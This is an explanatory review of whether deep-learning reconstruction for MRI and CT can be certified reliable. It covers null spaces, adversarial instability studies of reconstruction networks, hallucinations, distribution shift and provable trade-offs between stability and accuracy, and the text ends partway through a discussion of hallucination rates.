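# Can deep learning be certified reliable for safety-critical inverse problems, and what would a verification standard require?

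## What is an inverse problem, and what would it mean to certify a learned solver?

An inverse problem is the task of recovering an object from indirect and usually incomplete measurements of it. CT scanners record X-ray intensities and MRI scanners record radio signals. Neither set of numbers looks like a body, so a computer has to work backwards from them to an image that a doctor can read. Mathematicians write the problem as

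y = A(x) + e

Here x is the unknown object (in practice a long list of pixel values) and y is the list of measurements. The forward model A describes how the scanner turns an object into measurements, and e is noise. A reconstruction method is any rule that takes y and returns an image. If the rule contains a trained neural network, it is a learned reconstruction method.

In MRI the forward model is roughly a Fourier transform, because the scanner measures the spatial frequencies that make up the image. It measures only a few at a time, so scans are long, which is uncomfortable for patients and gives them time to move, as Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024) explain in their review *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*. Accelerated MRI saves time by skipping frequencies. At an acceleration factor of four, the scanner collects a quarter of the full set. In CT the forward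 model adds up how much X-ray energy the body absorbs along each of many lines, from many angles. Every scan exposes the patient to radiation, so hospitals would like to use weaker X-rays (low-dose CT, which makes y noisier) or fewer angles (sparse-view CT, which makes y shorter).

The same equation describes safety-critical problems outside medicine. Inspectors use industrial CT to look for cracks and voids inside aircraft parts. Radar systems compute the position and shape of objects from their echoes, and an aircraft or a vehicle may use the result to steer.

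### What the measurements leave out

Suppose an object has only two pixels, left and right, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A scanner measures only the left pixel, without noise, and reads 0.8. The object could be (0.8, 0.8), (0.8, 0.3), or (0.8, 0). Changing the right pixel never changes the reading, and the set of all such invisible changes is the scanner's null space. No computation can recover the right pixel from the reading, because the reading contains no information about it. Its value in the reconstruction comes from an assumption about what objects usually look like, which statisticians call a prior.

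Real scanners have the same gap on a larger scale. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical example. An MRI image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 unknowns, and fourfold acceleration leaves 16,384 measurements, so the null space has 49,152 dimensions. This count is for a simplified scanner with one receiver coil. Hospital scanners have several coils, each picking up signal from the body differently, and these differences supply some of the missing information, though noise becomes a serious problem as the acceleration rises.

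Faint measurements also cause trouble. Suppose the two-pixel scanner also records the right pixel, but at a thousandth of its true strength. Dividing by 0.001 restores the pixel exactly if there is no noise, but an error of 0.001 in the reading changes the restored pixel by 1, the full range from black to white. *Diffusion models for medical image reconstruction* (Webber and Reader, 2024) defines an ill-posed problem as one with no stable, unique solution. The scanner's problem is ill-posed in both cases, because the solution is not unique when the right pixel is unmeasured and not stable when it is measured faintly.

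### How reconstruction methods fill the gap

Filtered back-projection was the dominant method in CT for decades. It sharpens each X-ray projection with a filter, then spreads it back across the image along the lines on which the scanner measured it. *Patient-derived PixelPrint phantoms for evaluating clinical imaging performance* attributes its long use to speed and numerical stability, and notes that its noise rises steeply at low doses. The MRI counterpart is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns a full set of frequencies directly into an image. Like filtered back-projection, it uses no knowledge of anatomy. If some frequencies are missing, the simplest remedy is to replace them with zeros, which leaves blur or ghost-like patterns in the image.

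Regularisation adds some. The computer searches for the image x that makes the following sum smallest:

‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures the mismatch between the image and the measurements. R(x) is a penalty that is large for implausible images, and λ sets the balance between the two. Compressed sensing, which reached MRI in the 2000s, uses a sparsity penalty, which favours images that a few wavelets (small wave-shaped building blocks) can describe. In the two-pixel case, a penalty on differences between neighbours would give the right pixel the value of the left. Such penalties are crude. Webber and Reader point out that they are limited by our ability to describe a complex medical image mathematically. According to the review *AI for image quality and patient safety in CT and MRI*, strong settings on low-dose CT scans can give tissue an unnatural "waxy" look.

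Deep learning replaces the hand-written penalty with patterns learned from large numbers of earlier images. In the simplest design, a conventional formula makes a flawed first reconstruction and a network improves it. To train the network, developers take complete scans, discard part of the data, and adjust the network until its output from the reduced data matches the image from the full data. *Comparison of respiratory-gated and breath‑hold accelerated T2-weighted sequences for liver MRI* describes a commercial version on a United Imaging scanner, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared for clinical use. The manufacturer trained it on two million fully sampled images, 98% from human volunteers and the rest from phantoms (manufactured test objects). The product also uses compressed sensing and a term that ties the output to the fully sampled reference, so it does more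 than clean up a first reconstruction.

An unrolled network alternates physics with learned steps. Heckel and colleagues give the update for one well-known version, in which t counts the rounds:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − sₜAᴴ(Axₜ − y) + CNNₜ(xₜ)

The middle term adjusts the current image to agree better with the measurements (Aᴴ maps the mismatch from measurements back to pixels, and sₜ is the step size). The last term is a small convolutional network that removes noise and artefacts. The image is finished after a fixed number of rounds. In 2024, Heckel and colleagues counted unrolled networks among the best performers.

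Developers of diffusion models instead train a network to remove artificial noise from good medical images, which requires no scanner measurements. Reconstruction then starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, correcting the image towards the measurements between steps. Each run starts from different noise and so gives a different plausible image. If 99 in 100 training objects had matching pixels, an ideal diffusion model given the left pixel would return a matching pair in about 99 of 100 runs and a non-matching pair in the other. Webber and Reader consider this variation an advantage because it offers a measure of uncertainty. The same trained model can also serve several acceleration factors, but reconstruction is slow because each image takes hundreds or thousands of steps.

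*Artificial intelligence in imaging diagnosis of liver tumors* reports that the major manufacturers now sell scanners with deep learning reconstruction.

### How a reconstruction goes wrong

Instability is the failure that mathematicians have studied most, partly because experiments published in 2020 produced glaring artefacts from changes to the input too small to see. The usual yardstick is the stability constant, also known as the Lipschitz constant: the largest ratio of output change to input change over a stated set of inputs. Gottschling and colleagues use a local version. For a reconstruction method Φ, a measurement y and a radius ε, it is the largest value of

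‖Φ(z) − Φ(y)‖ / ‖z − y‖

over all measurements z that lie within ε of y. Dividing the faint pixel by 0.001 has a stability constant of 1,000. The change within the stated radius that damages the output most is the worst-case perturbation.

A reconstruction is data-consistent if passing it through the forward model reproduces the measurements to within the noise. A consistent reconstruction can still be wrong. With the left pixel measured at 0.8, every pair that begins with 0.8 is consistent, whatever the value of the right pixel. Gottschling and colleagues show that enforcing consistency does not prevent instability either.

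A hallucination is a plausible but false structure in a reconstruction, or the plausible removal of a true one. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, by Kc, Zeng and colleagues at the FDA (2026), gives an example from CT. A network that sharpened low-resolution images drew two loops of bowel where the patient had one continuous loop, and elsewhere added a structure resembling plaque. Nothing in the picture looked odd, and the errors were found only by comparing it with the normal-resolution scan. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, by Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues at the FDA (2026), describes the general hazard as a widening gap between how good an image looks and how much information it carries.

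Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) restricts the word to content that the reconstruction procedure has introduced or amplified, that looks like meaningful structure, and that does not match the true object. Blur and missing texture do not automatically count. Read strictly, this definition excludes an erased tumour, which Kc and colleagues include and which may well be the worse error for a patient. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues argue in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) that what counts depends on the application, since several reconstructions can reasonably explain the same measurements. Anyone setting a permitted rate of hallucination would first have to settle on a definition.

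Distribution shift is a difference between a network's training data and the data it receives in use, such as a different scanner, a different acceleration factor, or a disease absent from the training set. Gottschling and colleagues took a network trained only on pictures of ellipses and tested it on an image that also contained a bird and a logo. The network washed out the bird and logo and distorted even an ellipse next to them. Webber and Reader rate hand-crafted priors "excellent" in resilience to such shifts, diffusion models trained without scanner data "good", and networks trained on paired scans "poor". These ratings are reviewers' judgements, not measurements, but the ordering makes sense because a network trained on pairs learns the characteristics of a particular scanner along with the anatomy.

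### Four meanings of "reliable"

People who call a reconstruction method reliable may mean that it is stable to perturbation, faithful to the object being scanned, accurate on average, or safe for a clinical task. These claims are logically separate, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

Stability is the easiest property to isolate. A method that returns the same picture of a healthy brain for every patient is useless, but its stability constant is zero, the best possible value, because no perturbation of the measurements changes its output.

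The opposite case is a method that is accurate on clean data but inaccurate on noisy data. Division by 0.001 is an example, and *To be or not to be stable, that is the question* (2022) proves a general version. Suppose a method recovers every object in a given class from noiseless data with an error of at most δ. Then for any noise level, however small, there is some noise e within that level for which the method's error is at least ‖A†e‖ − δ. Here A† is the pseudo-inverse, the direct linear inversion of the scanner, which amplifies noise wherever the scanner's measurements are weak. So for a badly conditioned scanner, high accuracy on clean data makes a method less stable.

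A low average error can also hide failures on rare cases. Suppose that, for the scanner that measures only the left pixel, 99 patients in 100 have matching pixels and the hundredth has a lesion that darkens the right pixel by 0.5. One natural method copies the left pixel into the right. This method is exactly data-consistent, and it is stable because a change in the reading moves the image by only about 1.4 times as much. Its average error is just 0.005, yet it erases every lesion. Pairs of realistic objects that the scanner cannot distinguish limit every method, learned or not. The distance between the two objects in such a pair can be as large as a quantity called the kernel size.

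Whether the copying method is safe depends on what the doctor wants to know. It is fine for reading the brightness of the left pixel but worthless for finding lesions in the right one. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) draws a similar line between "impactful" hallucinations, which harm a device's performance, and "benign" ones, which have no significant effect. It adds that a benign hallucination can become impactful if someone later uses that part of the image to decide on care. So anyone claiming clinical safety has to name the operating domain, meaning the scanners, settings, patients and tasks that the claim covers.

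### Certificates and certification

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it serves its intended use. For example, the specification for a reconstruction network might require that the image never change by more than five times the change in the measurements. Verification checks whether the network stays within that limit, while validation checks whether radiologists who read the images find the tumours. A network can pass verification and still fail validation if the specification is wrong.

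"Certify" also has two meanings. A certificate is a proved bound on a system's behaviour over a stated set of inputs, valid under stated assumptions. Certification is a formal finding by an authority or independent body that a product meets stated requirements. An authority can certify a product based on tests and clinical studies without a mathematical proof, and a network can have a proved certificate without being approved for use in hospitals.

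The method that copies the left pixel can be certified stable with a one-line proof, and so can the method that always shows the same brain. Certifying faithfulness is harder because it requires assumptions about the scanner and the patient. Heckel and colleagues note that the forward model A is often only partly known, for instance when the patient moves or the magnetic field is uneven. A theorem about A applies to a real scan only to the extent that A describes that scan. As for the patient, one can validly prove that copying the left pixel gives the correct image for everyone whose two pixels match, but that proof doesn't cover the one patient in a hundred who has a lesion.

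## How unstable are learned reconstructions compared with older methods?

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) tested six neural networks in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* and concluded that deep learning typically produces unstable reconstruction methods. The established methods they tested for comparison withstood the same perturbations. Other groups then attacked the established methods and found that these break too. The evidence since then shows that small, carefully chosen perturbations can make widely studied networks produce images that suggest the wrong diagnosis, but it does not show that networks as a class are less stable than the methods they replace.

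### Six networks and three tests

The six networks came from papers published in 2017 and 2018. Four reconstruct MRI scans and two reconstruct CT scans.

The first test searches for a tiny worst-case perturbation. If f is the network, A the measurement operator and x the true image, it looks for a small change r to the image that moves f(A(x + r)) as far as possible from f(Ax). The search starts from some r, calculates which adjustment would alter the output most, makes that adjustment and repeats. For one network, AUTOMAP, Antun and colleagues perturbed the measurements instead of the image.

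The second test adds clearly visible details, such as playing-card symbols or the words "CAN U SEE IT", and checks whether they still appear in the reconstruction. The symbols stand in for something like a small tumour. The third test changes the number of measurements to check whether a network trained at one sampling rate gives a better image when it receives more data, as a conventional method does.

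| Network | Trained on | Tiny perturbations | Added symbols | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | MRI of brains, 60% of measurements | Severe damage | Preserved | Cannot accept them |
| Deep MRI | MRI of hearts, 33% | Severe damage | Preserved | Image improves |
| MRI-VN | MRI of knees, 15%, 15 coils | Severe damage | Partly lost | No improvement |
| Med 50 | CT of patients, 50 views | Moderate instability | – | Image worsens |
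| Ell 50 | CT of drawn ellipses, 50 views | – | Vanish | Image worsens most |
| DAGAN | MRI of brains, 20% | – | Heavily blurred | Image worsens |

(A dash marks a test for which the main article shows no result.)

Deep MRI had the most varied results. It preserved the added symbols and improved with extra data, but an invisible perturbation produced artefacts that a doctor could mistake for anatomy. Larger perturbations, still almost invisible, distorted the image beyond recognition, which is arguably less dangerous because a doctor would reject such an image. With AUTOMAP, a heart symbol drawn in the brain image faded as the perturbation grew, until it disappeared into what looked like ordinary scanner noise.

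Antun and colleagues also added random noise to the smallest Deep MRI perturbation, and the artefact remained. Nearby perturbations therefore do similar damage, which gives a real scan some chance of containing one. The researchers did not estimate that chance, and they allowed that large statistical tests might show such artefacts to be infrequent.

Antun and colleagues also reconstructed the same perturbed data with sparsity-based compressed-sensing methods, and those images hardly changed. This is good evidence that the networks were at fault, since another method could still recover the image from the same data. But they did not search for perturbations that would hurt the sparsity-based methods, as they had for the networks.

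### Attacking the older method as well

*Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (Genzel, Macdonald and März, 2020) makes the missing comparison with a classical method, total-variation minimisation. This method picks the image with the smallest differences between neighbouring pixels from those that match the measurements to within the noise. It is a demanding benchmark because, for images made of flat patches with few edges and for suitable measurements, its error is provably at most a constant times the size of the noise.

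Attacking a method requires knowing how its output responds to each small change in its input, which software can calculate automatically for a neural network. Total-variation minimisation is a search that runs for thousands of steps, so Genzel and colleagues wrote a shortened version that treats each step as a network layer and applied the same software to it. They started each attack from several random perturbations and kept the most damaging result.

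They trained more than 25 networks, ranging from a U-Net that cleans up a rough first reconstruction to an unrolled network they called ItNet. The tasks covered one-dimensional signals, handwritten digits, ellipses and real knee images from fastMRI, a public collection of MRI scans. In the main experiments, they added random noise to the measurements during training.

The table gives the average error as a percentage of the size of the true image, and the noise levels as percentages of the size of the measurements. "Worst" means the worst perturbation the search found.

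| Method | Knees, no added noise | Knees, 2.5% random | Knees, 2.5% worst | Ellipses, no noise | Ellipses, 8% random | Ellipses, 8% worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 8.4 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 0.4 | 5.5 | 20.7 |
| U-Net | 8.2 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20.4 |
| ItNet | 7.1 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 19.0 |

On knee images, the worst perturbation added 4.6 percentage points to the error of total variation, 2.1 to that of ItNet and 1.7 to that of the U-Net. The U-Net was the most stable of the three, but ItNet was the most accurate at every noise level. On ellipse images, all three methods had similar results. Every method did far better under random noise than under worst-case noise of equal size, so this gap is not specific to neural networks.

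Total variation, the classical method, had the lowest error in one case, when a worst-case perturbation of only 0.5% was applied to ellipses with gentle shading, which suit it almost perfectly. Its error was 2.5%, against 2.8% for ItNet and 4.3% for the U-Net. On handwritten digits, which suit it badly, a 10% perturbation raised its error from 15% to 51%, while ItNet's rose from 2% to 18%. How well a method's assumptions fit the images seems to matter at least as much as whether the method is learned.

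Genzel and colleagues also tested total variation on ItNet's worst perturbation for the ellipses, and the same false ellipses appeared. They suggest that the search had in effect drawn faint ellipses into the measurements, so a method that fits the data would show them. Perturbations designed against total variation did not transfer to the networks, but amplified total variation's known weaknesses, such as a staircase effect on smooth slopes.

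*Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) compared four methods under conditions closer to hospital MRI, using fastMRI knee scans recorded with 15 coils at fourfold acceleration. Two were trained networks: a U-Net and the end-to-end variational network (VarNet), an unrolled design that was then among the most accurate. The third was a wavelet-based compressed-sensing method of the kind many hospitals use. The fourth, ConvDecoder, is an untrained neural network. It is adjusted from scratch for each scan until its output matches the measurements, and its structure alone keeps the image smooth.

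For each of ten knee images, they built separate perturbations against each method, up to 8% of the size of the measurements, and then tested every perturbation on all four methods. Perturbations designed for the U-Net had a fairly mild effect on compressed sensing, as Antun and colleagues had seen. Perturbations designed for compressed sensing damaged it badly but had only a mild effect on the U-Net. Replacing the wavelets with other common building blocks made no real difference.

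Darestani and colleagues reported the errors only as curves. On these, ConvDecoder looks slightly more robust than the U-Net and compressed sensing, and VarNet slightly less robust. They warn against reading this as a ranking, because no search of this kind is guaranteed to find the true worst case. A method may look more robust only because the search came less close to its worst case.

### Why the experiments disagree

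Much of the disagreement arises because the studies made two different comparisons. Antun and colleagues tested whether a network fails on data that another method can handle, and found that it does. Genzel, Darestani and their colleagues compared the methods' worst-case errors when each method faced an attack designed for it. The stability constant is a property of a single method, so the second comparison is the right one for ranking methods. The first still matters in practice because it suggests that a network's mistake can sometimes be avoided with the data already in hand.

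Some of the instability comes from training without added noise. When developers make training data by discarding part of a full scan, the remaining measurements match the image exactly, because whatever noise the scanner recorded is in both. A network trained on such data doesn't learn to handle errors in its input. Genzel and colleagues trained the same ItNet with and without added noise, and without it the error on a handwritten digit rose sharply at a perturbation of about 15%. In a CT experiment with a 1% perturbation, the U-Net trained without noise amplified distortions that were barely visible in the initial reconstruction.

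They suggested that the networks in the 2020 tests had not seen noise in training. That cannot be the whole story. According to Antun and colleagues, AUTOMAP's training data did contain random noise, and AUTOMAP still failed badly. The amount of noise may matter, or the design of the network. (Training with noise as a deliberate safeguard is a subject for a later section.)

Training and data seem to affect stability more than network architecture does. Genzel and colleagues retrained the design behind Ell 50 and Med 50, a relative of AUTOMAP, and an unrolled network similar to Deep MRI, and all three held up well. However, they also changed the images and the sampling pattern, so the test does not isolate the effect of retraining.

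The sampling pattern also matters. The knee results in the table come from simulated single-coil measurements along 50 radial lines, about 17% of the full set. When Genzel and colleagues switched to the parallel lines of the original fastMRI challenge, they collected more data (23%), yet both total variation and the network showed line-shaped artefacts under attack. Parallel lines leave a gap in one direction, and image features that run in that direction are easy to disturb. This happens because of the scanner's null space, which is discussed in the next section.

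In the experiments with signals, digits and ellipses, the tuning favoured total variation, the classical baseline. Genzel and colleagues gave it the exact size of each perturbation for signals and digits, and for ellipses they chose near-optimal settings for each noise level. The networks got no such help, which strengthens the finding that they kept up. However, total variation gives knee images an "oil painting" look even without an attack, and a more refined classical method might have done better there.

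Finally, the studies measured error differently. Antun and colleagues showed pictures with arrows pointing at the artefacts. Genzel and colleagues mostly averaged the error over the whole image, and a small false structure barely changes that average. In their knee images, the strongest attacks produced structures resembling tiny vessels in the fat around the joint, while the U-Net's average error stayed below 10%. They found it reassuring that the centre of the knee, the part of most medical interest, was largely unaffected, but their attack was not designed to target the centre.

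### Attacks aimed at the diagnosis

In *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022) attacked a U-Net and VarNet at fourfold and eightfold acceleration, with noise of up to 2.5% of the measurements from each coil. They used fastMRI knee scans on which annotators had drawn boxes around injuries and other findings, and searched for the perturbation that did the most damage inside the box.

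A senior radiologist examined some of the results. In one eightfold-accelerated scan with 2% noise, the full data showed a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament. The perturbed U-Net image could be read as showing an acute injury, and the perturbed VarNet image as showing an old tear. In another scan, the attack made a ruptured ligament look more uniform, so a reader could miss the rupture. The same network's image of that region changed much less when the attack targeted the whole image. Morshuis and colleagues had therefore found a reason why the 2020 result, at similar noise levels, was reassuring.

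As the noise grew, VarNet and the U-Net lost quality at about the same rate, although VarNet's image was better to begin with. This surprised Morshuis and colleagues because VarNet, unlike the U-Net, repeatedly corrects its image towards the measurements.

They also pointed out that the perturbations were about as large as the thermal noise in the scans, and inferred that similar noise could plausibly occur in practice. Equal size is weak support for this, because random noise almost never points in the harmful direction. In Genzel and colleagues' experiments, random noise of 2.5% raised the U-Net's error on knee images by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the worst case.

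Their rotation test is harder to set aside because this perturbation can arise simply from how a patient lies. They simulated rotating the patient by up to 5 degrees either way, in steps of 0.1 degrees. In one case, a rotation of 4.9 degrees made the ligament fuzzy in the U-Net image and could have led a reader to diagnose a tear instead of a mild sprain. The same rotation had a negligible effect on an image from the full data. Image quality changed smoothly with the angle, and a sizeable range of angles gave a clearly worse image. On average, rotations did less harm than the optimised noise.

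Morshuis and colleagues did not attack a classical method, so their results don't show whether learned or classical methods are less stable. Memory limits also forced them to shrink both networks. VarNet, for example, had 8 rounds of correction instead of 12. They expected the full-size versions to behave the same way but had not checked. They also do not describe adding noise during training. A study that targeted the same region in attacks on a classical method and a network trained with noise would settle more of the dispute than either existing study does alone.

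*Robust Physics-based Deep MRI Reconstruction Via Diffusion Purification* (2023) reports similar weaknesses in MoDL, another unrolled network. A small worst-case perturbation degraded MoDL's images, and so did using the network at twofold acceleration after training it at fourfold, even though twofold acceleration provides twice as much data. The acceleration result repeats the third test of 2020 on a different network.

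### The 2026 attack with a chosen false detail

In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) tried to make networks add a short white line to the centre of their normal reconstructions. They searched for a perturbation of the measurements that would produce the line inside a small target region while leaving the rest of the reconstruction unchanged. The search ran for 150 steps, and no measurement could change by more than 0.000001 in the units of the data.

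The networks tested were U-Nets and VarNets with ready-made weights, trained on fastMRI. The perturbations to the measurements were small and changed simple zero-filled images by only 1 to 2%. The table shows the average change in the network's output and the structural similarity index, which equals 1 when two images are identical.

| Network and scans | Change in the output | Structural similarity |
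|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single-coil knees | 17% | 0.95 |
| U-Net, multi-coil knees | 23% | 0.82 |
| U-Net, multi-coil brains | 76% | 0.68 |
| VarNet, multi-coil knees | 42% | 0.93 |
| VarNet, multi-coil brains | 10% | 0.98 |

Individual scans varied widely around these averages. For the U-Net on brain scans, the standard deviation of the change was 107 percentage points, so some scans changed enormously and others very little. On knee scans, VarNet changed more than the U-Net by the first measure but less by the second, so the ranking of networks can depend on the choice of measure.

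The distortions often spread well beyond the white line. They changed the shape of the joint in knee images and resembled extra folds in brain images. Buğday and colleagues judged them biologically plausible, but they do not report a radiologist assessment like the one in the 2022 experiments.

Buğday and colleagues then tried to detect the false details by comparing each network image with a total-variation reconstruction of the same data, expecting the two to differ more than usual if the network had invented something. The scores for clean and perturbed scans overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could separate them. The test assumed that the attack does not affect total variation, which they took from theory and did not check. This is reasonable for perturbations built against a network, given what Darestani and colleagues saw when they swapped perturbations between methods, but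 it would not hold for perturbations built against total variation itself.

Buğday and colleagues' experiments do not support their paper's stronger concluding claim that such hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone. They found every perturbation through a search with full access to the network, and they did not measure how often random noise produces the same effect.

### New scanners, new anatomy and small injuries

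Instability concerns small changes to one scan, while distribution shift is a separate threat. Darestani and colleagues measured the effect of distribution shift and did not find that classical methods cope better with it. Their result contradicts the common expectation, reflected in Webber and Reader's ratings, that classical methods have the advantage here too.

They trained the networks on fastMRI knees, tuned compressed sensing and ConvDecoder on the same images, and tested all four methods on 18 knee scans from Stanford. The Stanford scans were acquired in three dimensions, with much thinner slices (0.6 mm instead of 3 mm) and more noise. All four methods lost a similar amount of quality, and the method that did best on the fastMRI knees was usually still the best on the Stanford scans. The same happened when they trained or tuned on knees and tested on brains, and vice versa.

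Compressed sensing learns nothing from anatomy, but it can still perform worse on new scans because someone has to choose the penalty weight λ, and a value that suits one set of scans can be wrong for another. This is easier to fix than the same problem in a trained network. A few images from the new scanner may be enough to reset λ, whereas the network may need larger and more varied training data.

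In a third experiment, Darestani and colleagues took 995 knee images, picked the 100 that a fifth network reconstructed worst, and found that all four methods did worse on them by about the same margin. These images are hard for any method because they have an unusual amount of fine detail, and an accelerated scan skips much of the data that encodes it.

Two observations qualify the result. VarNet was especially sensitive to the lower resolution of the Stanford data, and the comparison is fair to it only because Darestani and colleagues adjusted the data for it by hand. A hospital that connected the network to a new scanner without that adjustment would get worse images. Methods with equal drops in average score can also make different kinds of error. When trained on knees and tested on brains, the two trained networks left ghost patterns in some images, while ConvDecoder was steadier. Compressed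 sensing left such patterns with or without the shift.

Darestani and colleagues also measured the error in 22 knee images with real, small injuries, counting only the injured area. VarNet did best, followed by the U-Net, ConvDecoder and compressed sensing, the same order as for overall image quality. This is some of the better evidence in favour of networks because it concerns actual injuries, but the sample is small and pixel error does not measure diagnostic accuracy.

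### Which of these results apply to networks in use now

The 2020 results for the six networks are now mostly of historical interest. Ell 50, trained only on ellipses, was never a realistic candidate for use on patients. Deep MRI and MRI-VN matter more because they are early unrolled networks, a family that Heckel and colleagues still counted among the best performers in 2024.

The findings on VarNet are closer to current research practice than those on the U-Net, which is older and simpler and serves mainly as a baseline. Darestani et al., Morshuis et al. and Buğday et al. each successfully attacked versions of VarNet, most recently in February 2026 with publicly available weights. Neither set of findings automatically applies to hospital scanners, because none of these experiments attacked a commercial product, and products often combine a network with other methods, as the United Imaging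 system does with compressed sensing.

Diffusion models are a larger gap in the evidence, because none of the attacks described here targets one as the reconstruction method. Genzel and colleagues did not test generative models but expected them to be about as robust as the networks they tested. Darestani and colleagues did not test them either, and the 2023 work on MoDL uses a diffusion model only to defend another network. These attacks therefore provide no basis for ranking diffusion models against compressed sensing or VarNet.

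Heckel and colleagues concluded in 2024 that there was no conclusive evidence that the networks researchers have attacked are more sensitive to worst-case perturbations than sparsity-based methods. Heckel also co-wrote the 2021 comparison, so this conclusion is not independent. Buğday and colleagues lean toward the view that classical methods are more stable, but agree that the field has not reached a consensus. The 2026 attack does not change that, because it was never applied to the classical method.

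## Which errors can no reconstruction method avoid?

The attacks in the previous section exposed weaknesses in particular methods, but some errors remain with any method because the scanner does not record enough to rule them out. Two short derivations show how large these errors must be and what a method loses when it is designed to avoid them. Both use the triangle inequality, which says that the distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third.

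### One measurement, two possible patients

Suppose two realistic objects, x and x′, produce the same measurement y. A method that receives y returns the same image z whichever object was in the scanner. By the triangle inequality,

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − x′‖

The two errors on the right add up to at least the distance between the objects, so the larger error is at least half that distance.

Suppose a scanner measures only the left pixel of a two-pixel image and reads 0.8. A healthy patient's image is (0.8, 0.8), and the image of a patient with a lesion is (0.8, 0.3). Both images give the same reading but are 0.5 apart, so every method has an error of at least 0.25 on one of them. Copying the left pixel's value to the right pixel gives errors of 0 and 0.5. Setting the right pixel to 0.55 gives an error of 0.25 on both, the smallest possible worst-case error, but the result matches neither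 patient's image.

The feasible set of a measurement contains all realistic objects that could have produced it within the noise level. Its diameter is the distance between its two most distant members, and the kernel size is the largest such diameter over all measurements. Iagaru and colleagues recall from earlier work that no method can have a worst-case error below half the kernel size. They add that a method's error never exceeds the kernel size if its images are always realistic and consistent with the data, because the image and the true object then both belong to the feasible set.

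The kernel size can be small even when the null space is large. If every realistic patient had matching pixels, the scanner would still miss any change to the right pixel, but the kernel size would be zero and copying would always be correct. Noise can increase the kernel size. If noise can reach size ε, two objects share a feasible set whenever their noiseless measurements are less than 2ε apart, because a single measurement can then lie within ε of both.

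Iagaru and colleagues tested how noise affects the reconstruction of handwritten digits. They shrank the digits to 12 by 12 pixels, trained the same network design to restore the originals at three noise levels, and inspected 100 test images for each level. No two digits in the collection shrink to the same image, so the kernel size without noise is zero. The network trained without noise produced no hallucinations, even on the digits 1, 3 and 4, which it had not seen in training. The most similar shrunken digits differ by 0.2 to 0.4. Hallucinations appeared at a noise level of 0.3 and were more frequent and worse at 0.6.

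### The price of telling two objects apart

More often the two measurements are very close but not identical. A method can then distinguish the objects in principle, and Gottschling and colleagues show what this costs. Suppose a method Φ recovers both x and x′ from noiseless measurements with an error of at most η. Using the triangle inequality twice gives

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − Φ(Ax)‖ + ‖Φ(Ax) − Φ(Ax′)‖ + ‖Φ(Ax′) − x′‖

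The first and last terms on the right are at most η each, so the two reconstructions differ by at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2η. Dividing by the difference between the measurements gives

stability constant ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / ‖Ax − Ax′‖

Consider a scanner A = diag(1, 0.01), which records the left pixel at full strength and the right pixel at a hundredth of its strength. The objects x = (1, 0) and x′ = (1, 1) are 1 apart, but their measurements, (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), are only 0.01 apart. To recover both within 0.1, a method must return images at least 0.8 apart, so its stability constant is at least 0.8 / 0.01 = 80. (Gottschling and colleagues use one number, η, to limit both the reconstruction error and the gap between the measurements. With η = 0.1 their formula gives only 8, so it pays to keep the two quantities separate.)

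The same inequality can be read backwards, to find how accurate a method can be if someone limits its stability constant in advance:

| Stability constant at most | Smallest possible error on the worse of the two objects |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.475 |
| 50 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0 |

Limiting the change in the image to five times the change in the measurements forces an error of nearly half the brightness range on at least one of these objects. Raising the limit to 100 times permits perfect recovery, but makes the method as sensitive to noise as direct division by 0.01.

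Uneven accuracy also makes a method unstable. Suppose a method recovers x well but returns something far from x for a similar object with nearly the same measurements. Then a small change in the measurements of x causes a large change in the output, even though the method made a large error on only one of the two objects.

The bound is not specific to neural networks, but compressed sensing can escape it if the realistic objects are approximately sparse and the scanner satisfies a condition called the robust null space property. Two realistic objects with nearly equal measurements must then be nearly equal themselves, which rules out the troublesome pairs. This protection depends on both the scanner and the objects, so it does not hold for a patient whose anatomy does not fit the sparsity assumption.

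Two other papers reach similar conclusions. *To be or not to be stable, that is the question* covers scanners that, like diag(1, 0.01), record every feature, but some only faintly. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* proves that the stability constant of a deterministic method must grow as its images become more realistic and more consistent with the data. For example, if the right pixel of a real object is always black or white, a deterministic method that never shows grey must switch between the two at some reading. An arbitrarily small change in that reading can then flip the pixel.

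### How likely are hallucinations?

A stable method can hallucinate too. Suppose a method with stability constant L recovers an object with a certain detail to within δ, and the detail changes the measurements by at most δ. A scan of the same object without the detail, with noise of at most δ, gives measurements within 2δ of the earlier ones. The reconstruction therefore moves by at most 2Lδ and lies within (1 + 2L)δ of the image that contains the detail. For the scanner diag(1, 0.01), with L = 5 and δ = 0.01, a method that recovers a white right pixel to within δ will give that pixel a brightness of at least 0.89 when it is black.

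Gottschling and colleagues produced this effect with a network for fivefold accelerated MRI. They trained it to recover a brain image containing two added drawings, Mickey Mouse and a thumb. The Mickey Mouse lay in the scanner's null space, while the thumb clearly affected the measurements. When they removed both drawings from the object, the network correctly omitted the thumb but still drew the Mickey Mouse. With real training data, the detail could be a small tumour. A network might then add it to scans of healthy patients or, in the reverse case, remove it from scans of ill ones.

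The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but it used a drawing chosen to be invisible to the scanner. Gottschling and colleagues also prove results about how often hallucinations happen, and these need careful reading.

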